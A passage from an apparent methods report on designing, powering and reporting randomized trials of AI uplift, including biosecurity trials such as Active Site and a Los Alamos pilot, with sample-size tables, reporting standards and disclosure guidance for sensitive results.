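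Under the framework, researchers should also use the same instruments in both groups to look for harms, including over-reliance and loss of skill. A month after the trial, for example, the office could ask everyone to report a change of income without help. Researchers should also write down beforehand how the AI might fail to help and the signs of each failure. Applicants might ignore the assistant, copy its mistakes, or stop checking their own figures. A result near zero is much easier to interpret if the office recorded how often each of these happened.

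The framework suggests a minimum for agreement between human graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. Like kappa, that measure has the weakness of depending on how varied the forms are. One of the framework's examples is also wrong to say that the apparent effect of AI is inflated when weak participants leave the control group. Their leaving raises the control group's average, which makes AI look worse, as the office's example showed.

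For the last principle, the framework defines four levels:

1. Disclosure: the researchers say whether they registered the study, shared data and so on, and how.
2. Sharing: other people can find and use the data, code and materials.
3. Verification: an independent party confirms that the material is complete and that the code produces the reported results.
4. Repeatability: others reanalyze the same data in the same way, try different reasonable analyses, or run the study again with new people.

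The kinds of repetition at the fourth level can give different results. The framework cites work in the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original study's conclusion, but only 34% came close to its numbers. Effects in new studies were typically less than half the original size. For AI trials, a true rerun may be impossible once the provider withdraws the model, but others can still reanalyze the data. A team that can't keep the model available should therefore at least keep the data usable.

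The paper acknowledges that the framework has not been through systematic community review or a pilot, and that nobody has checked whether following it makes studies better. It says the new parts need expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or judge existing ones. This fits poorly with the rest of the paper, which presents the framework as a tool for both purposes. The paper also argues against a lighter version, on the grounds that the guidelines depend on one another, but a county office will need one. The office can get much of the framework's protection by registering a plan with one primary outcome, randomizing properly, and accounting for every participant it assigned.

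### A stricter threshold and the number of participants

The framework's most demanding rule lowers the p-value threshold for new claims that AI caused something from the usual 0.05 to 0.005. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. Direct replications and registered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group may be exceptions.

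The stricter rule makes the biggest difference when few of the tested effects are real. Suppose researchers run 100 trials, each with 80% power to detect a real effect, and the effect is real in 10 of them. At a threshold of 0.05, about 8 real effects and 4.5 false ones come out significant, so more than a third of the positive results are wrong. At 0.005, the expected number of false ones falls to 0.45, and only about one positive result in 20 is wrong.

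That protection takes more participants. By the normal approximation, the number needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96 at the 0.05 threshold and 2.81 at 0.005. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a new trial at the usual threshold would need

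n = 2.80² × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 318.

At 0.005, the first factor becomes 3.65², and n rises to 539. The table repeats the calculation for the success rates that the Active Site team had assumed and for those that its forecasters expected:

| Success rates without and with AI | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% and 40.4% (assumed in planning) | 67 | 113 |
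| 12.0% and 27.0% (forecast) | 106 | 180 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% (a doubling of the observed rate) | 318 | 539 |

The trial had groups of 76 and 77 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, it would have needed about four times as many people at the usual significance threshold and seven times as many at the stricter one. The team had calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power with a one-sided test, which was correct under its assumptions. Those assumptions affect the number of people needed more than the threshold does. Moving from the first row to the last multiplies the number by almost five, while the stricter threshold multiplies it by 1.7. Spending money on a larger pilot to estimate how many people succeed without AI may therefore be more useful than debating p-values.

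Large trials are easier in other fields. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 500 people did common workplace tasks. Two groups of 250 would give 80% power to detect an effect of about a third of a standard deviation at the 0.005 threshold. The framework suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations without a better estimate, so a trial of that size is about right.

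Some well-known findings would miss the stricter threshold. CentaurEval's gain from working with Copilot had a p-value of 0.007, and METR's first developer trial, whose interval began at a 2% slowdown, would miss it by more. Both remain useful evidence. The framework recommends reading p-values as degrees of evidence, not as a pass or fail. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold unless readers treat the threshold as a label for strong evidence.

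The rule is a poor guide for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A trial with 318 people per group would detect a doubling of the success rate 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only half the time at 0.005. For a claim that AI makes workers more productive, missing a real effect may be acceptable if it means fewer false alarms. In a study of dangerous skills, a missed effect could do more harm than a false alarm. A developer who wants to show that a model adds little should decide what increase would be worrying and then show that the interval excludes it. If the true success rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial with about 223 people per group would have an 80% chance of excluding a rise of 6.6 points. The framework suggests a similar approach, equivalence testing, for claims of little or no effect.

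### One result in the reporting form

The framework gives a sentence pattern for stating a trial's result, with places for the population, the AI access, the estimated change and its interval, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the scope. The main result of the Active Site trial would read like this:

A trial assigned 153 adults in the Boston area, all with very little laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Assignment to the models changed the share of participants who completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to +7). More evidence is needed to determine whether this result applies to newer models, practiced AI users or people without an equipped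 laboratory.

This form makes the interval easy to see. Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion. The upper end of the interval is 7 points, and the success rate without AI was 6.6%, so the data are barely compatible with a doubling. Their conclusion holds only if "substantially" means more than a doubling. The entry for AI access also shows that the trial involved more than one model. A careful writer would add there that the models had no safety classifiers, since ordinary users might have had more requests refused.

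The pattern uses "caused", which is an odd verb for a change that may be zero. "Had an estimated effect of" would be better. The pattern also doesn't show whether the researchers had planned the analysis. Their later estimate, that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, would fit the pattern too, and a reader couldn't tell that they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. Adding "planned" or "unplanned" to the sentence would fix this.

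*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers' safety reports include the scores of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals. The three scores are a good minimum, but an uplift ratio is unstable when few people succeed. In Active Site's study, 4 of 77 people succeeded with the models and 5 of 76 without, a ratio of 0.79. If two fewer people had succeeded without the models, the ratio would have been 1.32. Reporting the counts beside the ratio lets readers see how few successes it is based on.

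### Description instead of hypothesis testing

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory reject much of this approach. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report a pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task was to make harmless bacteria produce proinsulin, the protein that the body turns into insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had up to two attempts at a three-day procedure.

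| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the model had no effect, the o1 group would still lead by at least this much at the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues don't claim a significant result. They argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They say researchers should instead record in detail what people do and where they go wrong, and treat those observations as just as important as the success rates.

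The researchers' best evidence is what they observed during the work. While preparing the study, they let volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. People also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to text. The made-up buttons seemed to disappear with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. A success rate would have shown none of this. The observations also led the researchers to suggest that, as a safeguard, a model could refuse to explain how to operate particular laboratory equipment.

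One recommendation is to split the task into segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. When participants must complete each step before starting the next, few reach the last one, and the study yields little data on it. A segmented trial produces a result for every participant on every step. This would help a statistical trial as much as a descriptive one, although the trial would no longer show how many people could complete the whole task.

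Their rule for the number of participants is less convincing. They suggest that the group with AI have about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. But the probability of giving up determines how many times one person will try, not how often a new person succeeds. Even if 1% is the right success rate, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people. One success also wouldn't show that the AI was responsible.

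Variation between people is a reason to randomize and recruit more participants, so it doesn't rule out testing. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that nobody currently uses these studies for yes-or-no decisions, but developers make such a decision each time they judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. They can't use a record of ten people to estimate how much the model raises success, but they can use it to learn which step to guard, which part of the interface confuses people, and whether the task suits a larger trial.

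The office could use both approaches in turn. It could watch ten applicants fill in the form, find that several can't open the chat window, and fix that before spending money on a trial. To tell the county whether the assistant is worth buying, the office would then need an estimate from a few hundred people. The framework's guidelines include interviews, screen recordings and chat logs, so the disagreement is mainly about which kind of evidence should get most of the budget.

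Romero-Severson and colleagues also propose a way to save money later. A consortium would run one or more large trials, find the points where AI helps, and turn those points into automated tests for future models. These tests would be based on real difficulties rather than questions experts thought up. They would still need new trials occasionally, because better models may help at different points.

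### Existing standards for reports

Researchers planning an AI trial can start from medicine, which has long had checklists for trials. SPIRIT covers the protocol and CONSORT covers the report of the results, and each has a version for AI. According to the framework's review of earlier standards, SPIRIT-AI includes items on the system's intended use, its input data, the interface, and plans for handling updates. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. Both are written for a medical setting and a system that stays the same during the trial.

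| Standard | Written for | Use for a trial of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Protocols of clinical trials | Planning, with additions for changing models |
| CONSORT-AI | Results of clinical trials | Reporting, with additions for AI use in the control group |
| STREAM | Benchmarks on chemical and biological risks | Preliminary advice only |
| Evaluation Cards | Public benchmark results | Background on the model's scores |
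| The 33 guidelines | Trials of AI access | Planning and reporting, but untested |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for benchmark reports and covers trials in an appendix based on interviews with people who have run them. The appendix recommends training both groups in AI use, because if only the treatment group is trained, the training may also teach that group some biology. It also notes that in a shared laboratory, one participant's contaminated equipment can ruin another's samples, so their results are no longer independent. A company that recruits its own employees will probably get participants with more technical skill than many attackers have.

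*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically collects published benchmark results and flags what is missing, instead of relying on researchers to fill in a checklist. Across 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The underlying framework includes preregistration and research with human subjects, but the automatic system covers only details likely to appear in published material. It leaves decisions made before a test, such as a pilot or a commitment to a protocol, to preregistration systems, so a reader couldn't use it to check a trial's rule for dropouts.

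Developers have left many details out of their reports even for benchmarks. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of 23 applicable criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and at least one partly met another 8, but none met the remaining 7. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion.

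The omissions can change what a reader believes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test where the model picks one answer. On the harder version that the test's makers recommend, where the model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and roughly level with them on the rest.

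All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and some of their judgments were subjective, though they sent these judgments to the companies for comment. The reports date from spring 2025, and reporting may have improved since. The check also excluded uplift studies, whose reports could well be less complete, because a trial involves many more choices than a question set and the developers didn't fully describe even the question sets.

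### What to disclose when full results could aid misuse

Evaluators sometimes have good reason to leave details out of a report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government evaluators, may see more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of every weakness so they can fix it. Where test material is too dangerous to share, ISED recommends explaining how the evaluators made and checked it, and providing metadata and possibly synthetic examples.

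Most of the information readers need to judge a trial is safe to publish. Active Site's success counts don't help anyone make a virus, and neither do the number of dropouts, the hours allowed, the participants' backgrounds or the date of the registered plan. The chat logs are more likely to be dangerous, as is a record of which advice got people past which obstacle. That record is the main product of the descriptive approach, so a team that uses it to study misuse may be able to publish its success rates but have to share its most useful findings only with developers and governments.

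STREAM proposes giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing a statement from that party in the report. Reed and colleagues counted a withheld detail as reported if the report included such a statement. The statement should specify what the third party did, as in "we reran the analysis, and it followed the registered plan", rather than just "we reviewed the study".

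Researchers can also choose a task that they can describe safely. Active Site replaced the dangerous parts of the work with harmless materials, so it could publish its success criteria and analysis code, but the task resembles the real threat less closely as a result. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security still assessed the risks before it authorized publication. Two funders, including an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial. That doesn't rule out influence over publication, so a board that can block a paper should preferably have no members with a stake in the result.

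The framework's levels don't fit secret trials well, because verification at the third level builds on sharing at the second. On a strict reading, a trial could never reach the third level if only a government institute may see its data, even if the institute checked every calculation. A report on such a trial should therefore state separately who could see the data and who checked the results.
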